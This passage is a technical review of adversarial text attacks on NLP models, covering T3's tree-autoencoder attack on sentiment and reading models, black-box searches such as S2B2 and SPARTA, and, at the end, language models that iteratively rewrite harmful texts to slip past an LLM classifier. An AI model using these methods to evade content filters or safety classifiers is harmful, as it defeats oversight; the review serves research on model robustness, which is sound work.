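| Access to the victim model | None | Gradients |

### Encoding from the leaves to the root

The two networks together form an autoencoder, which learns to compress a sentence into a vector and then reconstruct it. T3's encoder is the Child-Sum Tree-LSTM, a design by Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*. An ordinary LSTM passes its state from each word to the next. A Tree-LSTM passes states up the tree, from each word to the word it depends on. The tree for "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" is:

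```
                ended  (root)
      +-----------+-----------+
    Trump       series      1989
      |           |           |
    Donald       the          in
```

The encoder starts with the leaves "Donald", "the" and "in", continues with "Trump", "series" and "1989", and finishes with "ended". At each word *j* it has the word's vector x_j and, from every child *k*, a state h_k and a memory c_k. It then computes:

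- h̃_j = Σₖ h_k, the sum of the children's states
- i_j = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾x_j + U⁽ⁱ⁾h̃_j + b⁽ⁱ⁾), the input gate
- f_jk = σ(W⁽ᶠ⁾x_j + U⁽ᶠ⁾h_k + b⁽ᶠ⁾), a forget gate for each child
- o_j = σ(W⁽ᵒ⁾x_j + U⁽ᵒ⁾h̃_j + b⁽ᵒ⁾), the output gate
- u_j = tanh(W⁽ᵘ⁾x_j + U⁽ᵘ⁾h̃_j + b⁽ᵘ⁾), the new content
- c_j = i_j ⊙ u_j + Σₖ f_jk ⊙ c_k, the memory
- h_j = o_j ⊙ tanh(c_j), the state passed up the tree

The network learns the matrices *W* and *U* and the vectors *b*. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. A gate value near 0 therefore blocks information, and a value near 1 lets it through. In an example from Tai and colleagues, the input gate opens for a verb and closes for a word such as "the". Since each child has its own forget gate, the network can keep most of the information from "Trump" and little from "1989". The state of the root, "ended",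 represents the whole sentence.

A sum can take any number of children in any order, which suits dependency trees, but it loses information. In "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", the root "called" has the same two children, so these equations give both sentences the same root vector. The trees match too, so the decoder, like SynPG, can't determine which of the two to reconstruct. This does little harm in an added sentence, whose meaning is unimportant, but it would matter if someone used the autoencoder to rewrite the input itself.

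### Decoding from the root to the leaves

The decoder receives the root vector *z* and the tree *s* without its words. It fills the root first, then the root's children, then their children. To fill position *j*, whose parent is *i*, it computes

o_j, h_j = LSTM([h_i; w_i; d_ij])

y_j = W · o_j + b

where h_i is the state at the parent, w_i is the vector of the word it has just chosen there, and d_ij represents the grammatical link between the two positions. The result y_j contains a score for every word in the vocabulary. For the position of "series", for instance, the decoder knows that the parent is "ended" and that it needs a direct object.

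Training minimises the reconstruction loss

L = −E[log p(*x* | *s*, *z*)]

averaged over training sentences *x*, where *z* is the encoding of *x* along its tree *s*. The loss falls as the decoder assigns a higher probability to the original words. Because the decoder always gets the tree, the vector doesn't need to store it, and a change to the vector affects only the choice of words.

Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, which they first parsed with Stanford's CoreNLP software. Its vectors have 300 elements. After 30 passes through the data, the average loss on unseen text was 0.63. If that is a loss per word in natural logarithms, the decoder typically gives the correct word a probability of about e^−0.63, or 53%. Some words in T3's output may therefore differ from the seed because the autoencoder reconstructed them poorly, rather than because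 the optimiser changed them.

The tree fixes which position depends on which, but not whether the words agree, so it doesn't ensure correct grammar, as Wang and colleagues say it does. One added sentence reads "donald trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985", with a singular article before a plural noun. The decoder also chooses the words at "Trump" and "series" without information about each other, since each depends only on its own parent. The decoder was trained on reviews, but its sentences are added to Wikipedia paragraphs about physics and television networks.

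### The objective

For the encoded seed *z*, T3 looks for a shift *z\** that solves

minimise ‖*z\**‖ₚ + *c* · f(*z* + *z\**)

The first term is the size of the shift. The function f measures how far the victim model is from the attacker's chosen answer, and *c* sets the balance between the two. Wang and colleagues took this form from an attack by Carlini and Wagner on image classifiers. For a classifier, with *z′* = *z* + *z\** and target label *t*,

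f(*z′*) = max( max_{i ≠ t} Zᵢ − Z_t , −κ )

where Zᵢ is the victim model's score for label *i* when it reads the text with the decoded sentence added. Suppose the victim predicts star ratings, and its scores for one to five stars are 3.0, 1.0, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.0. If the target is five stars, the gap is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0. When five stars becomes the highest score, the gap turns negative. The constant κ says how far below zero it is worth going, so with κ = 0 the attack gains nothing from making the victim more confident in the wrong rating.

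At that point only the size of the shift would still have a gradient, and an optimiser that kept going would shrink the shift while keeping the attack successful. T3's algorithm stops as soon as the decoded sentence succeeds as an attack, so it may never reach that point. It takes up to 100 steps per search and finds suitable values of *c* and κ by binary search. A small shift does not guarantee a small change in meaning, because its size is measured in the autoencoder's vector space.

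A reading model such as BiDAF has no fixed labels. It scores every word in the paragraph as a possible start of the answer, and again as a possible end. T3 adds up two gaps of the same kind:

f(*z′*) = Σ_{j=1,2} max( max_{i ≠ t_j} Z_j,i − Z_j,t_j , −κ )

Z₁ holds the scores for where the answer starts and Z₂ the scores for where it ends. The attacker wants the answer to start at t₁ and end at t₂.

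The optimiser needs to know how a small shift in *z* changes f, but between the two stands the decoder's choice of words. Picking the highest-scoring word is a jump. A tiny shift usually leaves the word as it was, so the gradient is zero, and then suddenly another word takes its place. Gradient attacks on text can get round this by replacing the jump with a softmax, which turns the scores into proportions:

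p_j = softmax(y_j / τ)

The victim can then take as input a blend of word vectors in these proportions, which changes smoothly with *z*. If "ends", "ended" and "left" score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature τ of 1 gives them proportions of 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 0.1, "ends" gets more than 99.99%. If the temperature falls during the search, the blend gradually turns into a single word. An attacker can't submit a blend to a real system, which accepts only actual words.

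### From the seed to the added sentence

The question "Who ended the series in 1989?" is asked about a paragraph on *Doctor Who*, and the correct answer is Jonathan Powell, the controller of BBC 1. An attacker who wants the answer "Donald Trump" first turns the question into a seed statement containing that name, "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989". The encoder then produces the seed's root vector, and the syntax tree stays fixed after that.

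The optimiser could now change any word, including the name. Gates prevent this. For each position *j* from t₁ to t₂, the program sets

y_j = g₁ ⊙ y_j + g₂ ⊙ x_j

where y_j is the decoder's word and x_j is the word in the seed. With g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 1, the seed's word stays. Wang and colleagues call this an answer-targeted attack. With g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, the decoder is free to choose, and the attack is position-targeted. The victim must then take its answer from a certain place in the added sentence, whatever words end up there.

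With the gates closed on "Donald Trump", the search produced "donald trump ends a program on 1988", and the victim model answered "donald trump".

| Position in the tree | Seed | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Donald Trump | donald trump (held by the gates) |
| Root | ended | ends |
| Article of the object | the | a |
| Object | series | program |
| Preposition | in | on |
| Year | 1989 | 1988 |

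All five free words changed, and each replacement has the same grammatical role as the original. The sentence is still close enough to the question for a model that matches related words to treat it as an answer, but a person would notice that it is about a different year.

For sentiment, the seed can be any sentence. Wang and colleagues copied one from the review and, in the attack on BERT, put the altered copy at the front. One negative review contained the sentence "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around". T3 added a copy with "chickens and chickens", and the prediction changed from negative to positive, although "chickens" is no more favourable than "donkeys". Another example is less convincing because the attack made the model classify a positive review as negative by adding a strongly negative word. In that review, "Food quality is consistent as well" became "Food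 quality is consistent appalled well".

### One vector or one for every word

The version described so far, T3(Sent), shifts only the root vector. T3(Word) instead gives every word its own vector and its own shift:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + mask · zᵢ*

A mask of 1 lets the optimiser change the word, and a mask of 0 protects it. Wang and colleagues call these vectors leaf embeddings, though the term is imprecise because many words in a dependency tree aren't at leaf nodes. In the example tree, "ended", "Trump", "series" and "1989" all have children.

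The root version can adjust 300 numbers, and each adjustment may affect every word in the sentence. If the word vectors are also 300 elements long, the word version can adjust 5,700 numbers for a 19-word sentence, the average length added in the sentiment experiments. It can also replace one word without changing the others. This makes the search much easier but weakens the connection between the words. In one review, T3(Word) added "It's quite busy and thieves very big but people don't normally stay accusing", where "thieves" replaced "not" and "accusing" replaced "long".

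Wang and colleagues compared the language of the two versions by showing crowdworkers 600 pairs of texts, with the same paragraph and seed within each pair. At least five workers judged each pair. The majority preferred the root version in 65.67% of pairs and the word version in 34.33%. Workers only compared the two versions with each other, so a preferred sentence may still not be good English.

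The 2019 version also uses word-level shifts in what it calls a scatter attack, which inserts separate words throughout the text. The inserted words don't form a sentence, but the attack still leaves the original words in place.

### Does avoiding shared words prevent contradictions?

The seed about Donald Trump contradicts the paragraph because it names a different person for the same event. If T3 added it unchanged, the question would have two conflicting answers. Jia and Liang had crowdworkers remove such sentences. T3 instead checks automatically that the added sentence shares no words with the sentence that contains the correct answer. If the two overlap, the search continues, and the attack fails if the search reaches the maximum number of steps. T3 applies this check only at the end of each attempt, and the objective has no term that discourages shared words.

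The rule works as intended in the *Doctor Who* example. The seed shares "the", "in" and "1989" with the answer sentence, while the final version shares only "a". The final version also removes the contradiction, because it gives another year and doesn't specify the program. The rule may also have helped with the question "Who served his dinner?", which is about the inventor Nikola Tesla. The answer sentence contains "his", so the added sentence can't use that word, and T3 produced "donald trump serves her supper".

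But two sentences can contradict each other without sharing a word. "Donald Trump alone brought every evening meal" would pass the test against the sentence about Tesla's headwaiter, and most readers would take it to be about Tesla's meals. The rule also rejects harmless sentences. "Another program began in 1989" would fail the test in the *Doctor Who* example because of "in" and "1989", although it doesn't contradict the paragraph. Comparing words exactly weakens the test further, since "serves" and "serve" count as different words.

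Wang and colleagues don't seem to have enforced the rule strictly either. Of seven reading examples they print for the root version, four share a content word with the answer sentence: "network", "networks", "free" and "concentrated". None of the four clearly contradicts the paragraph, partly because they make so little sense (one is "concentrated containers produce rapidly"). Sentences from a more fluent generator would lack this accidental protection, so people or an entailment model would need to check that each added sentence is compatible with the correct answer.

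Reviews have no answer sentence, so the rule can't apply to them. An added sentence with the opposite sentiment is evidence for the opposite rating, and readers were less accurate on the altered reviews than on the originals.

### Results on sentiment classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on sentiment classification with Yelp reviews, where the victim model had to predict the number of stars. They attacked BERT and a smaller self-attentive classifier, a recurrent network that learns which words to weight most. Both models were right about 70% of the time. The target was five stars for reviews below three stars and one star for reviews above three, so a shift of one star didn't count as a success. To test transfer, they tried sentences made for one model on the other. They compared the attack with Seq2Sick, a gradient attack without any syntactic constraint, and TextFooler, a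 black-box attack that replaces words. Both of these could change only the added sentence.

| Targeted success | BERT, white-box | BERT, transferred | Self-attentive, white-box | Self-attentive, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3, root | 46.6% | 18.7% | 75.6% | 33.5% |
| T3, words | 99.0% | 49.9% | 95.6% | 51.6% |
| Seq2Sick | 97.4% | 21.8% | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| TextFooler | – | 4.2% | – | 11.3% |

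The root version produces better language than the word version but succeeds much less often. Wang and colleagues mention the gap of 20 percentage points on the self-attentive model, but the gap on BERT is 52 points. They attribute the root version's lower success to the tree. The number of free variables probably contributes as well, since the word version is meant to use the same trees and still reaches 99%.

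In the white-box setting, T3(Word) barely beats Seq2Sick. Its advantage is clearer in transfer attacks, where it reaches the target on BERT more than twice as often as Seq2Sick. The root version of T3 transfers about as well as Seq2Sick.

The success rates for causing any wrong rating look better but need a correction. Wang and colleagues report that T3(Word) has a 99.3% success rate on BERT and lowers its accuracy from 70.3% to 0.6%. These figures can both be right only if the success rate includes the roughly 30% of reviews that BERT already got wrong. The root version's transferred success rate of 47.8% on BERT therefore means a loss of about 18 points in accuracy, and TextFooler's 31.8% means almost no loss.

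Scattered words, only 10 on average, had a targeted success rate of 97.6% in the white-box test on BERT, nearly as high as that of an added sentence. Their rate on the self-attentive model was 86.9%.

### Results on reading models

For reading comprehension, Wang and colleagues attacked BERT and BiDAF on the 1,000 SQuAD questions from Jia and Liang's test. Lower F1 scores mean a stronger attack.

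| F1 after a white-box attack | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.6 | 70.6 |
| AddSent | 52.6 | 32.0 |
| T3, root, chosen answer | 55.2 | 34.4 |
| T3, root, chosen position | 53.8 | 34.0 |
| T3, words, chosen answer | 47.3 | 23.6 |
| T3, words, chosen position | 33.2 | 17.6 |

The root version does slightly less damage than AddSent, which doesn't use gradients, but it doesn't need crowdworkers to repair its sentences and can target a particular answer. BERT gave exactly the targeted answer in 32.1% of cases, and BiDAF in 53.3%. With word-level shifts, these rates rose to 43.4% and 71.2%. Holding the answer fixed weakens the attack, probably because the gates leave fewer words to adjust.

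The baseline for targeted attacks, Universal Adversarial Triggers, reached 1.4% on BERT and 21.2% on BiDAF. This comparison favours T3 because T3 optimises a new sentence for every question, while a universal trigger is a single string of words that has to work in any paragraph.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that BERT is less robust than the older models, but the evidence doesn't support a general ranking in either direction. They base their conclusion on the drop in F1 score under the strongest attack, which was 55.4 points for BERT and 53.0 for BiDAF. BERT started 18 points higher, however, so it lost a smaller share of its score (63%, compared with 75% for BiDAF). On sentiment, the root version also succeeded much less often against BERT than against the self-attentive model.

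In the transfer test, the sentences aimed at a chosen position gave the following results. "Another BERT" is a separately trained copy.

| F1 after transfer | T3, root | T3, words | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for BERT, tested on another BERT | 52.0 | 36.4 | 51.9 |
| Made for BiDAF, tested on another BiDAF | 31.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Made for BERT, tested on BiDAF | 35.5 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Made for BiDAF, tested on BERT | 62.9 | 57.5 | 51.9 |

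Wang and colleagues say that all their methods beat AddSent when the two models have the same architecture, but their figures support this only for the word version. When the architectures differ, AddSent is stronger than either version. Its sentences exploit the keyword matching that many reading models shared, while an optimised sentence depends partly on the details of one model.

Scattering words through the paragraph didn't reliably produce a chosen answer in this task. When the attack had no target answer, inserting up to 30 words lowered BERT's F1 to 49.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reading model relies on the relation between the question and the surrounding text, so an isolated word is rarely a credible answer.

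### The seed, the tree and the position

Much of T3's success on reading models comes from the seed, the sentence the attack starts with. Wang and colleagues varied only the seed, keeping the word-level attack on BERT and the number of steps the same. A random sentence from the paragraph, with a fake answer, lowered F1 from 88.6 to 74.4. The sentence containing the real answer, with that answer replaced, lowered it to 55.2, and a statement made from the question lowered it to 33.2.

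To build the question-based seed, a parser splits the question into its verb and the verb's arguments, and the program removes the argument with the question word. It then finds the phrase in the paragraph that contains the model's original answer, replaces the answer with near neighbours in a vector space, and puts the result into the gap. This is close to the procedure of AddSent, which lowers BERT's score to 52.6 without optimising vectors. The experiment has no result for the question-based seed before optimisation, so it can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of a good distractor.

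The test of whether the tree helps has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues replaced the tree autoencoder with a sequential one, which reads and writes from left to right, and attacked BiDAF again. F1 fell only to 57.5, compared with 34.0 for the root version with the tree. But they shifted only the encoder's last state, so the decoder could still use the unshifted states of all the earlier words and may have copied the seed from them. The result shows that their sequential attack was weak, but it does not establish that syntax helps. A fair comparison would force the sequential decoder to work from one vector, as the tree decoder does.

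They also took sentences made to attack BERT and inserted them at three places in the text given to another copy of BERT. A stronger attack gives a higher percentage on sentiment analysis and a lower F1 score on reading comprehension.

| Position | Sentiment, root | Sentiment, words | Reading F1, root | Reading F1, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 21.7% | 82.0% | 47.0 | 36.3 |
| Middle | 17.4% | 67.8% | 56.7 | 43.4 |
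| End | 22.0% | 73.9% | 52.0 | 36.4 |

The middle was the least effective position in all four tests. Wang and colleagues suspect that BERT pays more attention to both ends of a text. T3 had also optimised the sentences for one position, the front for sentiment and the end for reading, which gave them an advantage there. This advantage can't fully explain the results, because the reading sentences worked at least as well at the front. For sentiment, truncation may also have contributed to the difference between front and end, because the classifier kept only the first 512 tokens of a long review and would have dropped a sentence at the end.

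### Using the autoencoder to rewrite the input

T3 can also change a sentence in place if the seed is the input itself. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses T3 this way as one of the 14 kinds of attack in its test set. The attack shifts the sentence's root vector and replaces the sentence with the decoded result. In one example, it changed "has" to "had" in a premise, producing "What's truly striking, though, is that Jobs had never really let this idea go". The new premise still contradicts the hypothesis that Jobs never held onto an idea for long, but the victim models changed their answer to *entails*.

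This turns T3 into a rewriting attack, so the new sentence now has to preserve the label. The objective does not ensure this, because it penalises only the size of the shift, and Wang, Xu and colleagues set *c* to 10,000, which makes that penalty negligible until the attack succeeds. The encoder's failure to capture who did what to whom also becomes a problem.

The filtering kept a rewrite only if it also fooled the other models used to generate attacks, it was among the closest to the original by an automatic similarity score, and at least four of five crowdworkers gave it the original label.

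| Success rate, before → after filtering | T3 | SCPN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 97.69% → 10.45% | 65.37% → 6.88% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 91.23% → 3.41% | 87.73% → 6.75% |
| Entailment (RTE) | 92.39% → 7.05% | 88.45% → 8.30% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 96.41% → 7.59% | 67.37% → 3.90% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 48.20% → 1.47% | 44.37% → 1.50% |

The lower figures aren't validity rates, because filtering also removes valid rewrites that fool only one model. Filtering also changes how the two methods compare. Before it, T3 succeeds more often on every task, as expected of an attack that uses the victim model's gradients. Afterwards, T3 still leads on sentiment and QNLI, but SCPN, which doesn't use the victim model, has about twice as many usable examples on MNLI and slightly more on RTE.

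## Searching for a harmful rewrite with feedback from the victim model

SCPN generates paraphrases without feedback from the victim model, while T3 needs the victim model's gradients. Many attackers lack access to gradients but can submit a text, see the model's output and use it to decide what to try next. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) sorts black-box attacks by the feedback they use. Blind attacks use none, decision-based attacks use the predicted label, and score-based attacks use the probability that the victim model assigns to each label.

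Probabilities are useful because they change before the label does. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, and one rewrite lowers it to 0.88 while another lowers it to 0.60. The label stays the same both times, so a decision-based attack has no basis for choosing between the rewrites, while a score-based attack can continue from the second. Each submission is a query, which may cost money or alert the model's operator, so an attack that needs thousands of queries is less practical than one that needs ten.

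### Sampling around a sentence's vector

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, search a space of sentence vectors, as T3 does, but without a syntax tree or gradients. Their generator *G* turns a vector of 100 numbers into a sentence, and their inverter *I* turns a sentence into a vector. They train the generator as part of a generative adversarial network, so that vectors drawn from a normal distribution produce sentences like those in the training data. The attack looks for the nearest vector that changes the victim's answer:

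x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

The simpler of their two search methods works as follows:

1. Compute the vector I(*x*) of the original sentence.
2. Draw 100 random vectors within a small distance of it, decode them and submit the sentences to the victim.
3. If no label changes, widen the range by 0.01 and draw again.
4. Once some labels change, keep the sentence whose vector is closest to the original.

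The other method also uses only labels, but it starts with a wide range and repeatedly halves it, which is about four times as fast.

The search range keeps growing until the label changes, so we would learn little about the victim from a high success rate. Zhao and colleagues instead compare the average distance the search had to go. On entailment, this was 0.12 for a simple classifier with 62% accuracy, 0.14 for an LSTM with 70%, and 0.26 for a tree-based LSTM with 89%. The simpler method uses 100 queries for every 0.01 of distance, so it needs about 2,600 queries to reach 0.26.

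A longer distance also means a less faithful sentence. In one example, the premise is that a man in blue jean shorts is grilling, and the original hypothesis, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. The simple classifier changed its answer at "The man is walking by the dog". The tree-based LSTM changed its answer from *contradicts* to *neutral* only at "A man is winning a race", which isn't a paraphrase of the original. *Neutral* is also the correct answer for that sentence if the two men are different people.

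Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small shift keeps the sentence in the same class. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses per question, people judged 81% of the sentences that fooled the LSTM to be similar to the original, but only 58% of those that fooled the tree-based LSTM. Neither figure measures how often the entailment label stayed the same.

The search can also find failures other than a wrong label, since it needs only a yes or no after each query. Zhao and colleagues used it on Google Translate in October 2017 to find English sentences with two verbs whose German translations had only one. For example, the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" omitted "eating".

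### Learning from unsuccessful attempts

When a batch of sentences fails, Zhao and colleagues' search learns only that it should look farther away. Moraffah and Liu's attack, S2B2, also learns in which direction to look. It encodes the sentence with a pretrained autoencoder and adds random shifts δ₁, …, δ_p, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It then measures the loss of each decoded sentence:

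L = max(0, log F_y − max_{i≠y} log F_i) + λD

The first term is a gap like the one in T3's objective, but between the victim's probability F_y for the correct label and its highest probability F_i for any other label. D measures how dissimilar the two texts are, using an automatic score, and λ sets its weight.

To lower the average loss, the attack needs its gradient with respect to μ. It can estimate this without the victim's gradients by weighting each shift by its loss:

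gradient ≈ (1/p) Σᵢ Lᵢ (δᵢ − μ) / σ²

In one dimension, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, suppose a shift of +1 has a loss of 0.2 and a shift of −1 has a loss of 1.0. The estimated gradient is (0.2 − 1.0)/2 = −0.4. Gradient descent moves μ against the gradient, so the next shifts will centre on a slightly positive value, nearer to the more successful sentence. S2B2 repeats this for up to 50 rounds of 20 queries, or 1,000 queries per text. The attacker also needs the victim's training data, or similar data, to adapt the autoencoder.

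### SPARTA

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov et al., 2025) applies the same idea to models that find objects in images. In reasoning segmentation, a model receives an image and an indirect query, such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?", and marks the object's pixels. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67.

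SPARTA rewords the query and leaves the image unchanged. It uses SONAR, a multilingual text autoencoder with a billion parameters.

1. The encoder turns the query into a vector z₀, which becomes the starting value of the mean μ.
2. The program draws 32 vectors from a normal distribution around μ and decodes each into a query.
3. The victim model marks a region for each query. The reward is −IoU, so it is highest when the region is most wrong.
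4. The program subtracts a learned estimate of the usual reward and rescales the result. This gives the advantage A, which is positive for queries that did more damage than expected.
5. It adjusts the mean and spread of the distribution so that vectors with a positive advantage become more probable, and penalises the squared distance between μ and z₀.
6. It decodes the new μ and saves the result, then returns to the second step. It does this 100 times.

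The adjustment in the fifth step uses proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method. For each vector, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where ρ is the vector's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. When A is positive, the objective stops increasing once the vector has become 20% more probable, so one lucky query can't pull the search far in a single update.

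The search makes 100 × 32 = 3,200 queries. It doesn't need access to the victim's internals, but computing the reward requires the correct region. Researchers have this region in their datasets, but an outside attacker would have to mark it by hand.

The distance penalty is the only protection for meaning during the search, and grammar depends on the decoder. Distance in SONAR's space doesn't depend on meaning alone, either. One coordinate follows the length of the text almost linearly, with a correlation of −0.96, so a much shorter paraphrase lies farther away even if it means the same. Zinkovich and colleagues therefore filter the saved queries afterwards. They keep a query only if

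- it lowers the IoU;
- it has the same capitalisation and final punctuation as the original;
- its sentence vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.825 to the original's;
- a language model, Qwen3-32B, gives it 5 out of 5 for meaning and grammar.

The attack selects the query that lowers the IoU the most from those that pass the meaning and grammar checks. The researchers labelled 310 pairs by hand and found that only 67% of those that passed the checks were valid paraphrases. Many of the counted successes probably changed the query's meaning, since a query for something else is likely to lower the IoU a lot.

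An attack succeeds if an accepted query lowers the IoU by at least 10% relative to its original value, for example from 0.67 to 0.60. These are the success rates against LISA 7B, the smaller version of a widely used segmentation model, on two datasets:

| Attack on LISA 7B | Feedback | LLMSeg-40k | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, which replaces single tokens | Gradients | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| One plain paraphrase by Qwen3-32B | None | 25.1% | 24.9% |
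| PAIR, in which Qwen3-32B revises its paraphrase ten times | IoU | 22.5% | 23.4% |
| SPARTA | IoU | 42.4% | 40.8% |
| Most harmful result of all four | | 58.1% | 68.7% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 68% comes from the last row, which combines four attacks. SPARTA alone reached 23% to 44.5% across six versions of three segmentation models. Even quite small losses of overlap count as successes in the combined figure.

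SPARTA's advantage over the language model baselines may also come partly from the number of attempts. PAIR had ten attempts per query and the plain paraphrase had one, while SPARTA tested 3,200 candidates and saved 100. A single unguided paraphrase achieved more than half of SPARTA's success rate on LISA 7B. On another model, LISA++, PAIR outperformed SPARTA on ReasonSeg, 31.8% to 23.1%.

SPARTA's search can only find sentences that its decoder can generate. Zinkovich and colleagues note that some of the resulting queries seem unnatural, which they attribute to the limits of current text autoencoders.

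### Replacing sentences and phrases

An attacker can avoid the autoencoder by preparing a list of paraphrases and searching through their combinations. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) do this for long texts in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, replacing first whole sentences and then words.

1. Split the text into sentences and generate up to 15 paraphrases of each, using a model from Wieting and Gimpel's ParaNMT project. Discard those that fall below a similarity threshold.
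2. Put each paraphrase into the text in turn, and keep the one that most increases the victim's probability for the wrong label.
3. Repeat until that probability reaches 0.7, or until the attack has changed 20% of the sentences (60% for emails).
4. If the probability is still too low, use the victim's gradients to find the five words with the most influence on it.
5. Try combinations of replacements for those five words, keep the best, and repeat until the attack succeeds or has changed 20% of the words.

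The sentence stage needs only the victim model's output probabilities, but the word stage is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients. Gradients are less useful for sentences because a paraphrase usually changes the number of words, so the gradient at a given position may no longer correspond to the same word.

A ten-sentence text can have 150 sentence candidates, each of which needs a query. The word stage could need far more queries, because 15 replacements for each of five words give 16⁵ combinations, or about a million, counting the option of leaving a word unchanged. The method is presumably practical because the similarity filters leave far fewer combinations.

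Lei and colleagues prove that their greedy search has the same 63% guarantee as Ribeiro and colleagues' choice of rules when it attacks certain convolutional and recurrent classifiers. The proof again depends on submodularity. In a convolutional network, for example, each filter passes on only its strongest response to any part of the text, so after one replacement has produced a strong response, a second can add only the amount by which it exceeds the first. But the proof requires text windows that don't overlap and output weights that are never negative. It also covers only recurrent networks with a single hidden unit, while the LSTM in the experiments had 512.

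The attack sharply lowered accuracy on all three tasks. The comparison with word replacement used the same word lists but allowed more replacements.

| Task | Victim | No attack | Up to 50% of words | Sentences and up to 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake news? | CNN | 93.1% | 70.5% | 35.4% |
| Real or fake news? | LSTM | 93.3% | 22.8% | 16.5% |
| Spam? | CNN | 99.1% | 63.5% | 48.6% |
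| Spam? | LSTM | 99.7% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Positive or negative review? | CNN | 93.6% | 41.2% | 23.1% |
| Positive or negative review? | LSTM | 96.4% | 29.2% | 30.0% |

The two attacks also use different word searches, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing sentences, but a separate test on reviews does. Replacing up to 10% of the words succeeded on only about 5% of reviews, but paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences beforehand raised this to almost 60%. In a long, favourable review of a dog groomer, paraphrasing one sentence was enough to change the LSTM's prediction from 100% positive to 100% negative. The sentence described the pricing as "cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there", which the paraphrase changed to "cheaper than some of the big names below".

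Five people then labelled a sample of original and altered texts. Their majority vote was correct for all the altered reviews, 80% of the altered emails and 50% of the altered news articles. Lei and colleagues say that people did about as well on the originals. If so, readers can't tell real from fake news in this dataset, so their labels can't show whether a rewritten article is still a valid example.

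*Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) presents MAYA, which rewrites the phrases of a constituency parse, so an edit can be as small as a word or as large as a sentence. When the victim model returns probabilities, MAYA picks the rewrite that most lowers the probability of the correct label.

Every comparison takes a query, and according to Chen and colleagues, earlier attacks needed hundreds for one success. They reduce the number by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded decisions. MAYA attacks a set of texts, and a second model, the agent, learns from MAYA's choices which edits are likely to work. The agent can then choose an edit without testing every alternative on the victim. They report that the agent needs significantly fewer queries, whether the victim returns probabilities or only labels. The agent saves queries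 only after it has been trained, so it is most useful to someone who wants to attack many texts.

Such attacks take computing time as well as queries. The attack in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) uses additional language models to check whether an edit keeps the label, and takes about a minute to produce one adversarial example against BERT.

### How much does the feedback help?

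Moraffah and Liu combined several ways of generating candidates with several ways of searching them, so that they could measure the value of feedback separately from the quality of the candidates. The victim model was BERT, which classified news by topic (AG News) or film reviews by sentiment (IMDB). The figures are success rates in percent.

| Dataset and source of candidates | No feedback | Labels | Probabilities choose a candidate | Probabilities guide the next candidates |
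|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, S2B2's autoencoder | 69.1 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| News, adversarial network | 62.9 | 70.2 | 73.1 | – |
| News, paraphrases | 63.4 | 68.1 | 75.2 | – |
| Reviews, S2B2's autoencoder | 40.1 | 45.9 | 52.3 | 62.2 |
| Reviews, adversarial network | 38.9 | 44.6 | 57.4 | – |
| Reviews, paraphrases | 38.2 | 42.9 | 54.7 | – |

In every row, success rises with more feedback. Labels add 5 to 7 points, and using probabilities to choose among candidates adds another 2 to 13. The last column applies only to S2B2, because a list of paraphrases doesn't define a direction in which to continue.

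The differences probably overstate the value of feedback. S2B2 may submit 1,000 sentences while a blind attack does not search, and more attempts alone raise the success rate. The success rates without feedback are also suspiciously high. A faithful paraphrase of a sports report is still about sport, so it would be surprising if BERT misclassified more than 60% of such paraphrases. Many of the rewrites may no longer be about the original topic. Moraffah and Liu checked meaning with an automatic similarity score, which averaged between 0.50 and 0.72 on the news data, and did not ask people to label the rewrites.

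### Language models that revise their own rewrites

A large language model can both propose a paraphrase and interpret the victim's response to it. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents two such attacks. Both receive only the victim's label and revise the text for up to eight rounds.

The Dynamic Deceptor uses language models in four roles. One explains why the victim probably gave its answer, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text accordingly, and a fourth scores the rewrite's similarity to the original. If the victim's label hasn't changed or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with this information. The Static Deceptor has only the rewriter and the similarity check, and the rewriter receives fixed instructions along with the outcome of its last attempt.

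The victim models were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, which were prompted to classify texts. In the main experiment, the same model was both attacker and victim. The goal was to get harmful texts past the classifier.

| Success rate | GPT-4o, Dynamic | GPT-4o, Static | Llama, Dynamic | Llama, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
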